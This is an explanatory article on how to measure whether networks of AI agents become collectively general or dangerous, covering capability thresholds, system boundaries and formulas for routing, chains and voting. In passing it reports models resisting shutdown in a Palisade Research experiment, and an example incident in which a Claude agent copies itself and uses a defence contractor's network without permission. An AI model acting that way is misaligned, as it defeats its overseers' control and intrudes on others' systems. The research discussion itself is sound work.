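# Detecting when a network of AI agents becomes collectively general or dangerous

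## What it means for a network of AI agents to cross a capability threshold

An AI agent is an AI model that a program runs in a loop so that it can plan, use tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and act on the results. Many agents now work in groups, passing tasks, files and messages to one another. A group may be able to do tasks that none of its members could do alone. If so, it could become dangerous, or about as versatile as a person, even though no model in it has changed and each has passed its own safety tests. Detecting when this happens is an open problem. Researchers have borrowed ideas from machine-learning evaluation, game theory, information theory, physics and finance, but no method is standard yet.

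### Agents, scaffolds and networks

Engineers call the software around a model its scaffold. The scaffold gives the model instructions, memory and tools, and controls what happens after each step. It can also turn similar models into specialists. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, observe that a scaffold built around one field's working methods tends to help in that field and may make the model somewhat less capable in others.

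An orchestrator is an agent or program that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the example of a financial report. The orchestrator asks one agent to search for market news and company filings, a second to extract revenue and income figures from the filings, and a third to run code that analyses the trend. It then writes the summary itself. An agent network is any set of agents that can affect one another's work through messages, shared files, tools or payments, even if they have no orchestrator and nobody designed them as a group.

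In 2026, a large team of this kind found an enzyme system with DNA repeats like those of CRISPR, the bacterial machinery behind modern gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents analysed more than 200,000 sequences, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*. Human researchers then tested the finding in the laboratory, and researchers were still investigating what the system does in nature when Anthropic announced it in September.

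### How developers set thresholds for single models

A capability threshold is a level of capability at which people have agreed in advance to treat a system differently. AI developers already use thresholds for single models. They name a dangerous capability, typically in cyberattack, biological or chemical weapons, or automated AI research. They then test each new model for it and add safeguards or restrict access if the model has it.

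Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, shows the procedure in use. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It meets CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It released Fable 5.1 to the public with biological safeguards, and gave only vetted people and organisations direct access to Mythos 5.1. It had responded similarly to a cybersecurity capability in June. According to its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), queries on some sensitive topics went to a weaker model,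 on average in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Developers can't draw as sharp a line as the word "threshold" suggests. For the next model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of people work on biological problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again decided that the model fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what higher number would have triggered the threshold. The thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to those for automated AI research and for novel weapons.

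The threshold for automated AI research already depends on more than one model, because the speed of a company's research depends on many agents and people working together. A test of one model can only approximate that speed, so the nonprofit evaluator METR tried to measure it directly. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's central estimate, which was that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz objected when Anthropic did not treat Mythos 5.2 as having crossed the threshold. In its September system card, Anthropic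 had judged that the previous model, Mythos 5.1, remained well below the company's human researchers and engineers, and that its effect on the pace of internal AI research was in line with current trends.

### General and dangerous are different targets

"General" refers here to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which has several competing definitions. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework (Morris and colleagues, 2023) treats intelligence as continuous and multidimensional. It sets out stages on the way to AGI and rates systems on both capability and generality, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) explains. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) instead uses one fixed standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten cognitive domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of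 human abilities, adapts psychological tests designed for people, and computes an overall percentage. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and long-term memory storage was an especially weak domain. Stronger models have since replaced both.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a fuller testing procedure. They list eight basic faculties (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions) and two that combine them (problem solving and social cognition). Evaluators would give the same unpublished tasks for each faculty to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper-secondary education. The resulting profile would show what share of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. A system that scored above the median on all ten would at least match half the sample on each faculty. One that scored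 below the median on even a single faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work.

This procedure could be applied to a group almost unchanged. Burnell and colleagues score what a system accomplishes, regardless of how, and recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They note that modern systems may call other AI systems as well. The Levels of AGI should also transfer, because a group's output has quality and breadth just as a model's does. *A Definition of AGI* is harder to apply to a group because its tests come from a theory of individual minds. A shared file store could raise a network's memory score without any member remembering more. Burnell and colleagues face a version of this problem too, because a system that looks up a historical event has shown that it can search, not that it knows history. Their remedy is to give the human participants the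 same tools. That may not be enough for a network, because the human sample consists of individuals, and a team of people with shared notes seems a fairer comparison for a team of agents.

A network can be dangerous without being general. It may need only one narrow skill, such as breaking into well-defended computers, even if it can't do ordinary tasks like planning a holiday. A test for generality therefore has to cover every domain, and one persistent weakness is enough to reject the claim. A test for danger can cover a short list of harmful tasks, but it should report each result separately because one success is enough and an average score would hide it. A general system should also succeed routinely, whereas an attacker may accept a much lower success rate. With a 20% chance of success per attempt, an attacker has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

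### The hypothesis that general capability appears first in a network

Most work on AI safety assumes that AGI would arrive as a single system, which its developer could test before release. In a December 2025 paper, revised in May 2026, Tomašev and colleagues ask researchers to take seriously the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, in which general capability first appears across a group of agents, none of which is general. The agents have different skills and tools, and they route each task to whichever of them can do it best. If no single agent can do a task, they break it up or work on it together. This division of labour lets the group get around the limits of any one member, such as how much text it can handle at once or which tools it can use.

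Part of their case is economic. Most tasks don't need a frontier model, so businesses buy cheaper specialists, which then have to be coordinated. Common protocols that let agents find and call one another make this cheaper. If integration stays expensive, the network stays sparse and general capability comes later. This is good reason to expect large networks of specialists, but less reason to expect generality to appear there first, because a single expensive model could become general while most businesses continue to buy cheaper ones. The hypothesis holds only if the best individual agents have gaps in their abilities for long enough that other agents can fill them.

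Tomašev and colleagues leave open how the transition would happen. Skills could accumulate slowly, or a better orchestrator could suddenly make good use of existing agents. The transition might also happen without a central orchestrator, if agents borrow or buy skills directly from each other. The network might include people too. Tomašev and colleagues would still count such a network as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work while people handled only narrow specialist jobs or physical work.

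They propose recognizing patchwork AGI when a network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, and these tasks span enough cognitive domains to meet a threshold for general intelligence. They also suggest signals to monitor in a running network, such as the formation of stable, tightly connected clusters of agents. They concede, however, that patchwork AGI "may lack a clear moment of arrival". If the change is continuous, monitors would have to track how fast collective capability is growing as well as set an alarm at one level.

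### Defining capability and collective gain

The criterion does not fix how often counts as "routinely", how much the network may spend, or how many domains are enough. Putting it in symbols shows where these choices enter. Take a list of tasks, a required probability of success p, and a budget B that caps what a system may spend on a task in computation, money and time. The capability of a system S is the set

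C(S) = {tasks that S completes within B with probability at least p}.

For a network N with members 1 to n, the collective gain is

G(N) = C(N) \ (C(1) ∪ C(2) ∪ … ∪ C(n)),

that is, the tasks in the network's set that belong to no member's set. For the comparison, each member working alone receives the same total budget B as the whole network.

Suppose agent A can solve tasks 1 to 3 and agent B can solve tasks 3 to 5. The union of their sets is five tasks, 1 to 5. Together the agents solve tasks 1 to 7, so the collective gain is two tasks, 6 and 7. Comparing the sets is safer than subtracting the totals. If the agents interfered with each other and lost task 1, the pair would solve six tasks. Subtracting five from six would give a gain of one, although the pair would still have two new abilities.

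The recognition criterion combines crossing a threshold with collective gain, but this small example shows that either can occur without the other. Suppose tasks 1 to 5 come from five different domains, and a network counts as "general" if it succeeds in all five. A network that uses a simple program to send each task to the right agent crosses this threshold with no collective gain. Tasks 6 and 7 might both lie in one domain, in which case the gain is real but is weak evidence of generality. If task 7 is a cyberattack, though, that gain alone could put the network over a threshold for danger. An evaluator would do well to report both the full set of tasks the network can complete, which shows whether it has crossed a threshold, and its gain, which shows how much of that ability would have been missed by testing the members individually.

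The equal budget matters because extra attempts can look like teamwork. Suppose p is 50% and an agent solves task 6 in 40% of attempts. If the attempts are independent and someone can check the answers, two copies with one attempt each will produce at least one correct answer 64% of the time. The pair seems to have gained a task compared with one agent making a single attempt, but one agent making two attempts would also reach 64%.

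Which resources the budget limits can matter as much as its size. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. It applies the same reasoning to searching for needles in an enormous haystack, since many workers could split the search between them. The enzyme search looks partly like this. If the budget limits only computation, one agent reading the sequences in turn might have managed it, and 950 agents would add only speed. If the budget also includes a deadline, speed is itself a capability, so the team has a real gain. It also matters which tools each agent has. In the financial example, no single agent can produce the report because each has a different tool, but an agent with all of the tools might well produce it alone.

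Statistical noise can also easily put a task on the wrong side of a 50% line. METR runs each task six times, and three successes in six are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 88% (a 95% interval). A gain of two tasks out of seven, measured this way, could be chance.

### What single agents can already do

How much agents gain from working together depends on what each can do alone, and that has changed quickly. The most widely cited summary of an agent's individual ability is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task must take a human expert for the agent's expected success rate to be half. METR estimates the expert's time for each task in a collection of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against that time. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes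 and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two agents with the same horizon could therefore fail at different tasks, and a partner might help most on tasks that one of them always fails.

Tomašev and colleagues describe the skills of single agents as patchy, citing a horizon below three hours for most models, a figure that is now out of date. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. The interval for the later model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR's collection contained so few long tasks, and in May METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*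 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates models on a collection that includes longer tasks. The best models, among them OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Outside METR's collection, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model that took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can check every step.

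How far this carries over to messier work is disputed. METR asked models to design evaluations that its own staff could use, and according to Faisal none was good enough, although Opus 5.5 came close. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal company data to estimate the length of real work tasks that models complete successfully 80% of the time. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. The benchmark figures are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different treatments of the human data barely changed the doubling time, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend therefore seems more reliable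 than any single estimate, and both apply best to work with checkable answers.

Some single models now meet capability thresholds by themselves, which is the most important change for a network measure. A network that includes Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capability because that model does, so no theory of networks is needed to detect it. A network measure is more useful for CB-2, which no Claude model had reached as of November, in Anthropic's judgment. It would also be useful for networks of weaker models that each fall short of CB-1, and for networks whose members have safeguards that block different parts of a task. Collective gain could also still be large in judgment-heavy work, where single agents remain weak.

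A network's measured gain over a single agent also goes out of date as its members improve. In January 2026, a network that reliably completed 20-hour software tasks would have had a clear gain over Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon was about five hours. By November, one agent could have been expected to complete many of those tasks alone.

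## Deciding which agents, tools and people count as one system

The formula for collective gain requires a known list of the network's members, which real networks rarely have. The choice of system boundary, the line between the system and its surroundings, can therefore determine the result of a test. If an evaluator draws the boundary tightly around each agent, every agent may fail a test of general capability. A system that includes the internet and everyone who uses it would have passed long before AI agents existed, because it can do whatever people can do. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, encounters the same problem in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a fixed rule. Without some constraint, the whole grid would trivially count as one individual.

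The collective gain also depends on how the system inside the boundary is divided into members. If a company treats an orchestrator and its nine subagents as a single agent, the gain is zero by definition, because a network with one member can't do anything that its member can't. If the company adds a human analyst to the list of members, any task the analyst could do alone no longer counts toward the gain, even though the agents work as before.

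### Common ownership or control

The simplest rule groups all the agents that one organisation owns or controls. The evidence is easy to obtain from contracts, account records and permissions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, similarly distinguishes deployments where one organisation governs every agent, where several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, and where agents interact in an open environment with no central authority.

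Grouping agents by owner can exclude some that belong to the system and include others that don't. A company that deployed every agent in its customer-service system may still not control the whole system. Reid and colleagues warn that the system grows as soon as a customer uses an agent to deal with the company, and nobody at the company governs that agent. When Reid and colleagues consulted businesses in 2026, they also found that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them by design. A company's travel-booking agent and its code reviewer, for example, may never affect each other's work.

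### A shared goal

Another rule groups agents that pursue a goal together. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the best-known version, in which a group can be an agent in its own right. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, requires the group to have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. List looks for evidence of this in the group's behaviour. Economists explain what a firm does by treating it as a single profit-maximiser, and List argues that if such explanations are indispensable, there is provisional reason to accept that the firm really is an agent, even if its members disagree with one another. The pedestrians on a street don't qualify, and neither do villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, because each villager remains a separate agent. Not everyone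 accepts this account as the right starting point. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts it with an evolutionary account, based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, in which individuals synchronise their intentions.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) applies a goal-based rule to AI. It imagines identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna won't deter her, so the law has to treat the twins as two agents. If each is happy as long as either of them succeeds, punishing one leaves their joint plans intact, and the law has to treat them as one. Copies of an AI model could be like either pair. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research as a sign that some models' concern extends to their copies. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more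 when a prompt said the machine held their only copy. A change in behaviour after one added sentence is weak evidence of such concern, and Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

Grouping agents by shared goals doesn't work for measuring the capability of a market. Tomašev and colleagues point out that self-interested agents linked only by prices could together do more than any one of them could alone, as people do in financial markets. These agents may have no shared goal, so an evaluator looking for one would miss an ability that any buyer could use. Goals are better evidence of who is responsible for an action than of what a network can do.

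### Dense communication

An evaluator could use message logs to group the agents that exchange the most messages. This works without a theory of the agents' goals, but the number of messages is a poor guide to their importance. Two agents may exchange thousands of status updates while a third sends the one password that makes the job possible. Similarly, Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, distinguishes agents that merely change in step from those whose coordination improves performance.

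The logs may also omit the channel that connects the agents. Reid and colleagues count agents linked only by a shared file as connected, and those agents might never send a message.

### Functional dependence

The rule most directly based on capability counts a part as belonging to the system if removing it leaves the system unable to do something it could do before. In the earlier notation, part i belongs to S if C(S) contains a task that C(S without i) does not. To apply the rule, an evaluator needs a list of tasks and enough repeated trials to tell a real loss from noise.

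If a part belongs to the system only when removing it makes the system fail, parts with backups are wrongly left out. Suppose an orchestrator can use either of two identical agents to run code. Removing either one alone has no effect, so neither counts as part of the system, although removing both would make the job fail. An evaluator who removes parts in combination will find two smallest working systems, each with the orchestrator and one code-running agent, so there is still no single boundary. The rule can also include too much, because the network would fail without electricity or its cloud provider. Someone therefore has to decide which removals are relevant.

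Many networks run several copies of one model, which also makes it hard to decide where one system ends and another begins. Doubrovinski notes that comparing the contents of two exact copies can't show whether they are separate individuals, and proposes disturbing one of them. The two are separate if only the disturbed copy's future changes. For agents, an evaluator might plant a false note in one agent's memory and check whether another's work changes. Doubrovinski also proves that, in cellular automata, neither a record of what happened nor a record of which interventions made a difference is enough on its own to identify the individuals. If the same holds for agents, ordinary logs could fit several ways of drawing the boundaries.

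### Predicting its own future

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, wanted to identify living individuals without relying on features such as cell membranes. Their idea is that an individual carries information about itself from the past into the future. Let Sₙ be the state of a candidate system at step n, and Eₙ the state of its surroundings. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. A vertical bar means "given that we already know". They define three quantities:

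A\* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ)

A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ)

nC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ)

A\*, or organismal individuality, measures how much the system's present state helps predict its next state. A, or colonial individuality, measures how much the present state adds to that prediction once the surroundings are known. The last quantity, nC, measures how much the surroundings add once the system's present state is known, so a low value means that the system is nearly self-contained.

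Suppose agents P and Q each start with a random bit, and each copies the other's bit at every step. With the boundary around P alone, A\* is zero and nC is one bit, because P's next state depends entirely on Q. With the boundary around both, A\* is two bits and nC is zero, because the pair's current state fully determines its next state.

Adding R, an unrelated agent that keeps its own random bit, raises A\* to three bits. Krakauer and colleagues show that neither individuality measure falls as the system grows, so finding a precise boundary requires a penalty for size. A flat penalty per agent doesn't help in this example. Below one bit per agent, the best group is all three, and above one bit, every group scores below zero. A penalty that grows with the square of the group's size can single out the pair. At 0.25 bits times the square, the pair scores 1 and the trio 0.75. But at 0.1 bits,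 the trio scores 2.1 and the pair 1.6. The boundary therefore depends on the size of the penalty, which the theory doesn't specify.

Searching for the best boundary also takes a lot of computation. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* gives 2ⁿ − 2 ways to split n variables into a system and an environment. With one variable per agent, 20 agents allow over a million splits, and the 950 agents in Anthropic's enzyme search would allow more than 10²⁸⁵. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the idea to modelled ecosystems, where a group of species counts as an individual if it predicts its future better than any of its parts does and adding anything to it makes the prediction worse.

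A larger problem here is that self-prediction doesn't measure capability. A program that cycles through a fixed schedule predicts its own future very well but can do almost nothing. A capable customer-support network would seem to be driven by its environment, because its every step depends on what customers ask.

### Three networks

The table gives the likely verdict of each rule in three typical cases.

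| Rule | Orchestrator and subagents inside one company | Unrelated agents trading services in a market | Agents that share only a code repository or message store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common control | One system, along with the company's other agents | One system per owner | Depends on who owns the agents |
| Shared goal | One system, if the subagents keep to the orchestrator's goal | Many systems | One system if they are working on a joint project |
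| Dense communication | One system, centred on the orchestrator | Clusters of regular trading partners | No system if only direct messages count, one if shared files do |
| Functional dependence | The orchestrator and any subagent without a substitute | A different system for each task | One system, including the store, if later work needs earlier entries |
| Self-prediction | Probably one system during a job | Probably small clusters, if trading is stable | One system only if the store is inside the boundary |

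The rules mostly give the same boundary for the company, so an evaluator there could start from ownership and leave out agents that never affect the work. The market is much harder. A small buyer agent might only be able to write requests and make payments, but use them to hire a translator, a programmer and a data analyst. It resembles the virus that Krakauer and colleagues discuss, which encodes only a small fraction of the proteins it needs and takes over its host's machinery for the rest, yet keeps its own identity. Testing the buyer alone would reveal almost nothing. The relevant system is the buyer together with everything it can afford to hire, so the boundary depends partly on the budget in the definition of capability.

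Agents that share only a store, such as a codebase or message board, can still work as a team. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that agents doing the same thing to the same codebase or task queue get in one another's way, which gives them an incentive to take complementary roles, such as coder and reviewer, without an orchestrator. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) describes a space on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, where people can add their own agents to a group that coordinates through a shared message board. If systems were defined by ownership, this group would count as a separate system for each owner, even though its agents coordinate.

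The store where agents save what they learn usually belongs inside the system boundary. According to *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026), a collective of agents keeps its knowledge in prompts, logs and databases. If an evaluator resets the store before a test, the network loses whatever its members saved there. The case for including a store is weaker if it holds public documents that existed before the agents arrived.

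### People inside the boundary

Tomašev and colleagues concede that including people arguably makes patchwork AGI trivial, because agents may easily reach general capability with human help. They try to limit the human role by defining a weaker sense of the term, in which agents set the objectives and coordinate while people do narrow jobs.

A consulting firm could have fifty agents that search, calculate and write drafts, and five staff who choose the projects, decide which analyses to trust and rewrite the conclusions. The firm might pass a broad test of general capability, but it isn't patchwork AGI even in the weaker sense, because people supply the objectives and all the judgement.

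Suppose the firm then installs an orchestrator that chooses the projects and sends the staff short questions, such as whether an argument is sound or which of two plans is better. If the orchestrator accepts every answer and the work fails without them, the staff still supply all the judgement, even though the agents formally set the objectives and the people do narrow jobs. People in narrow jobs can contribute most of the system's ability, because a one-word answer from an expert can decide the result.

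An evaluator could check by rerunning the tasks with answers from people who lack the staff's expertise. The weaker sense fits if performance falls only in a few specialist areas. If it falls across most domains, the general capability belongs to the agents and staff together. Customers who only submit requests can stay outside the boundary, since the evaluator can supply the same requests in the test.

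It is also hard to say what it means for agents to set the objectives. Arbel and colleagues describe an agent told to plan a poetry reading. It has to settle the venue, the guest list and any clashes, which the user may never have considered. Almost every agent sets objectives if choosing such subgoals is enough, but very few do if the original request must also come from an agent. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, argue that no agentic system frames the problem it is solving. That would disqualify today's networks on the stricter reading. But an employee doesn't lack general ability just because a manager frames the problems, so who sets the objectives seems more relevant to control than to capability.

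Tomašev and colleagues do not apply this condition consistently. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe AGI as a mature economy of agents in which people mainly orchestrate and verify. That economy would fail their own test, even in the weaker sense, because people would be doing the coordinating.

### Theorem provers, search engines and other tools

An agent already includes some tools, since its scaffold connects it to them. A theorem prover, a program that finds or checks formal proofs, seems to be part of an agent if it runs on the agent's own machine. A search engine that another company operates seems more like part of the agent's surroundings. The dependence rule doesn't distinguish between the two, since an agent may fail a task without either.

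For a test, it matters more whether the tool gives this network an advantage that others lack. Burnell and colleagues propose giving human participants the same tools as the AI system, and the same approach works for comparing networks. If all the networks can use the search engine, it can stay outside the boundary as a fixed condition of the test. If only one network's owner has a prover, the prover belongs inside. The evaluator should record both tools, because the agents would lose some of their capability if the search company blocked them.

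Deciding what to count becomes harder when tools turn into agents. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) counts any component that takes a prompt and returns a response as an agent, with or without tools. Reid and colleagues require a loop. If a company puts a language model in front of its search engine to turn each request into a query, the network gains an agent under the first definition but not the second, even if it can do exactly the same tasks as before. *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects on similar grounds to the European Commission and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, which define agentic AI by the presence of several coordinated agents. That definition would exclude a single system, however autonomously it operated.

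Some tools also give an agent access to people. An agent that finds an old forum post is using a tool, but if it posts a new question and waits for an expert to reply, it has a human helper. The evaluator should then examine the reply as in the consulting firm example.

### Choosing the boundary by purpose

No rule for drawing the boundary works in every case, so an evaluator can start from the decision the measurement has to support. Someone who may need to stop a network should include the agents, stores and accounts that one authority could switch off, and find out what would keep running afterwards. Someone worried about misuse should include everything one attacker could reach, such as models from several companies and public tools, regardless of who owns them. In the market, these two boundaries differ widely because an attacker may be able to hire sellers that no single authority can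 shut down.

Philosophers and lawyers already choose boundaries to suit the question they are asking. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), researchers who ask which AI systems might have interests of their own look for coherent desires or values, while others need to count AI minds to assign responsibility. Arbel and colleagues use two boundaries for one example incident, in which a Claude agent makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection and consults other companies' agents, and the group ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. Investigators have to trace each agent to its owner or user to find out whether a person is liable, but the law has to group agents that share goals to deter the agents themselves.

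They propose that the law create the second kind of boundary through an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people own and AI agents run. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate. Because the A-corp would hold the money and computing power its agents need, the agents in charge would have good reason to share control only with others that had the same goals. A register would then replace a difficult measurement, at least for agents that belonged to an A-corp. The register would still be an incomplete guide to capability, because an A-corp could hire outside services that greatly extended what it could do.

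If evaluators choose the boundary of a network to suit their purpose, whether the network is general has no definite answer until they state that boundary. Two evaluators could study the same agents, disagree about whether they are general, and both be right. A company could even pick a boundary that kept its network below a threshold, perhaps by leaving out the agents it rents. Critics can object that this makes generality a matter of convention, but once the boundary is stated, whether the system completes the tasks is a matter of fact, just as a city's population is a matter of fact once its limits are set.

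Evaluators can make manipulation harder by stating the system's boundary before the test and by testing several boundaries. They could start with the agents alone, then add private tools and shared stores, public tools, people in narrow roles, and finally the people who direct the work. The most informative result is the smallest version that passes. If the network passes only when its human directors are included, there is little reason to credit the agents with general capability. If the agents and their shared store pass by themselves, evaluators don't need to decide whether the internet counts as part of the system. There may be several smallest versions when parts can replace one another, and in a test for danger the most important is the one an attacker could most easily assemble.

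## Predicting a system's capability from the abilities of its parts

Once an evaluator has decided which agents belong to a system, the easiest way to estimate what they can do together is to calculate it from what each can do alone. Testing every possible team is impractical for all but the smallest networks. Several formulas exist for combining the agents' abilities, and each describes a different way of working together. The same agents can score well above a capability threshold under one formula and well below it under another.

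### Sending each task to the best member

In the simplest arrangement, a router sends each task to one member. If member i completes task t with probability qᵢ(t), a perfect router gives the group a success probability of

P(t) = max(q₁(t), q₂(t), …, qₙ(t)).

Suppose one agent completes 90% of programming tasks and 40% of translations, and another completes 40% of programming tasks and 90% of translations. On an even mix of the two task types, each agent alone completes 65%, and the pair completes 90% when each task is routed to the agent that is better at it. The collective gain is zero, as in the earlier routing example.

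The formula makes the strong assumption that the router knows which member is best at each task. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models a set of mathematics problems. The best model solved 83.6% of them, and 94.8% were solved by at least one model, so perfect routing would have added 11 percentage points. In a separate test with 15 models, a trained router scored 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. A language model that read a summary of each model's strengths sent every question to the same model. Chen's explanation is that the wording of a question reveals little about which model will answer it correctly. Routing should be easier among agents with different tools, because a request to translate a letter, for example, should clearly go to the translator.

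Chen also derives a ceiling on the accuracy of any system that always outputs one of its members' answers, whether it chooses by routing, voting or some other rule. The ceiling is 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every member gets wrong. This suggests a test for collective gain. A group that beats the ceiling must be doing more than choosing among finished answers, provided the evaluator gave each member the group's full budget when measuring β.

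### Chains, repeated attempts and checks

Many groups pass work along instead. If a task needs n steps and step i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the chain succeeds with probability

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Ten steps at 0.9 give 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The formula assumes that the steps fail independently and that nobody repairs an earlier mistake. It is very sensitive to the quality of the parts. At 0.95 per step the chain succeeds 60% of the time, and it crosses a 50% threshold when its members reach about 0.93. (A later section discusses whether such steep rises count as jumps.)

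Repeated attempts raise the odds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a reliable checker can recognise a correct answer, then k independent attempts succeed with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If an agent has a 20% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. But attempts at the same task are rarely independent. An average of 20% might mean that the agent succeeds 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest. With five attempts per task, it would then solve only 46% of the tasks, and it could never solve more than half, however many attempts it made. GPT-5's results in METR's tests looked partly like this, since it always failed on about a third of the tasks of a certain length.

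The checker matters just as much. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in ten, and the group submits the first answer it accepts. The group then succeeds 58% of the time with five attempts, and can't exceed 71% even with unlimited attempts, because 29% of the answers the checker accepts are wrong. A checker that accepts right and wrong answers equally often adds nothing. Chen measured this effect in a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and a stronger one takes over when a checker rejects the answer. The cascade initially beat a random choice between the two models, at the same cost, by 12.1 points. When Chen degraded the checker until it was almost guessing, that advantage fell to 1.2 points.

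Checks are most valuable inside a chain. If each of n steps allows k checked attempts, then

P = [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]ⁿ.

With up to two attempts at each of ten steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the chain's success rate rises from 35% to about 90%. This adds little work because only failed steps need a second attempt. The group makes about 11 attempts in total, plus the checks. If it checked only the final result and reran the whole chain after a failure, it would do more work and succeed only 58% of the time. If it checked every step but missed half of the mistakes, it would succeed 57% of the time.

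A single agent could follow the same procedure and check its own work, so an improvement from checking is not necessarily a collective gain. A separate checker is worth adding if it catches mistakes that the first agent misses, which depends on how similar their errors are.

### Majority votes and correlated errors

A group without a checker can vote. Three independent voters, each right with probability p, reach a correct majority with probability

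P = p²(3 − 2p).

If three independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time. When voters choose between two answers and are usually wrong, voting lowers accuracy. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

These figures depend on independence, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If they always did, a thousand copies would be worth one vote. For cases in between, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of N voters who are right, when each pair has an error correlation of ρ:

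p(1 − p)/N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The variance shrinks towards zero as the group grows if there is no correlation, but never falls below p(1 − p)ρ if the correlation is positive. The same formula gives the number of independent voters that would be equally reliable, N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ], which can't exceed 1/ρ however many voters join.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one such item would be expected if they were independent. At the same correlation, 90 judges would be equivalent to only 2.5 votes, whereas halving the correlation among the original nine would give 3.5. The correlation was higher in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), at 0.96 for trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, which made the three equivalent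 to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% if they had been independent.

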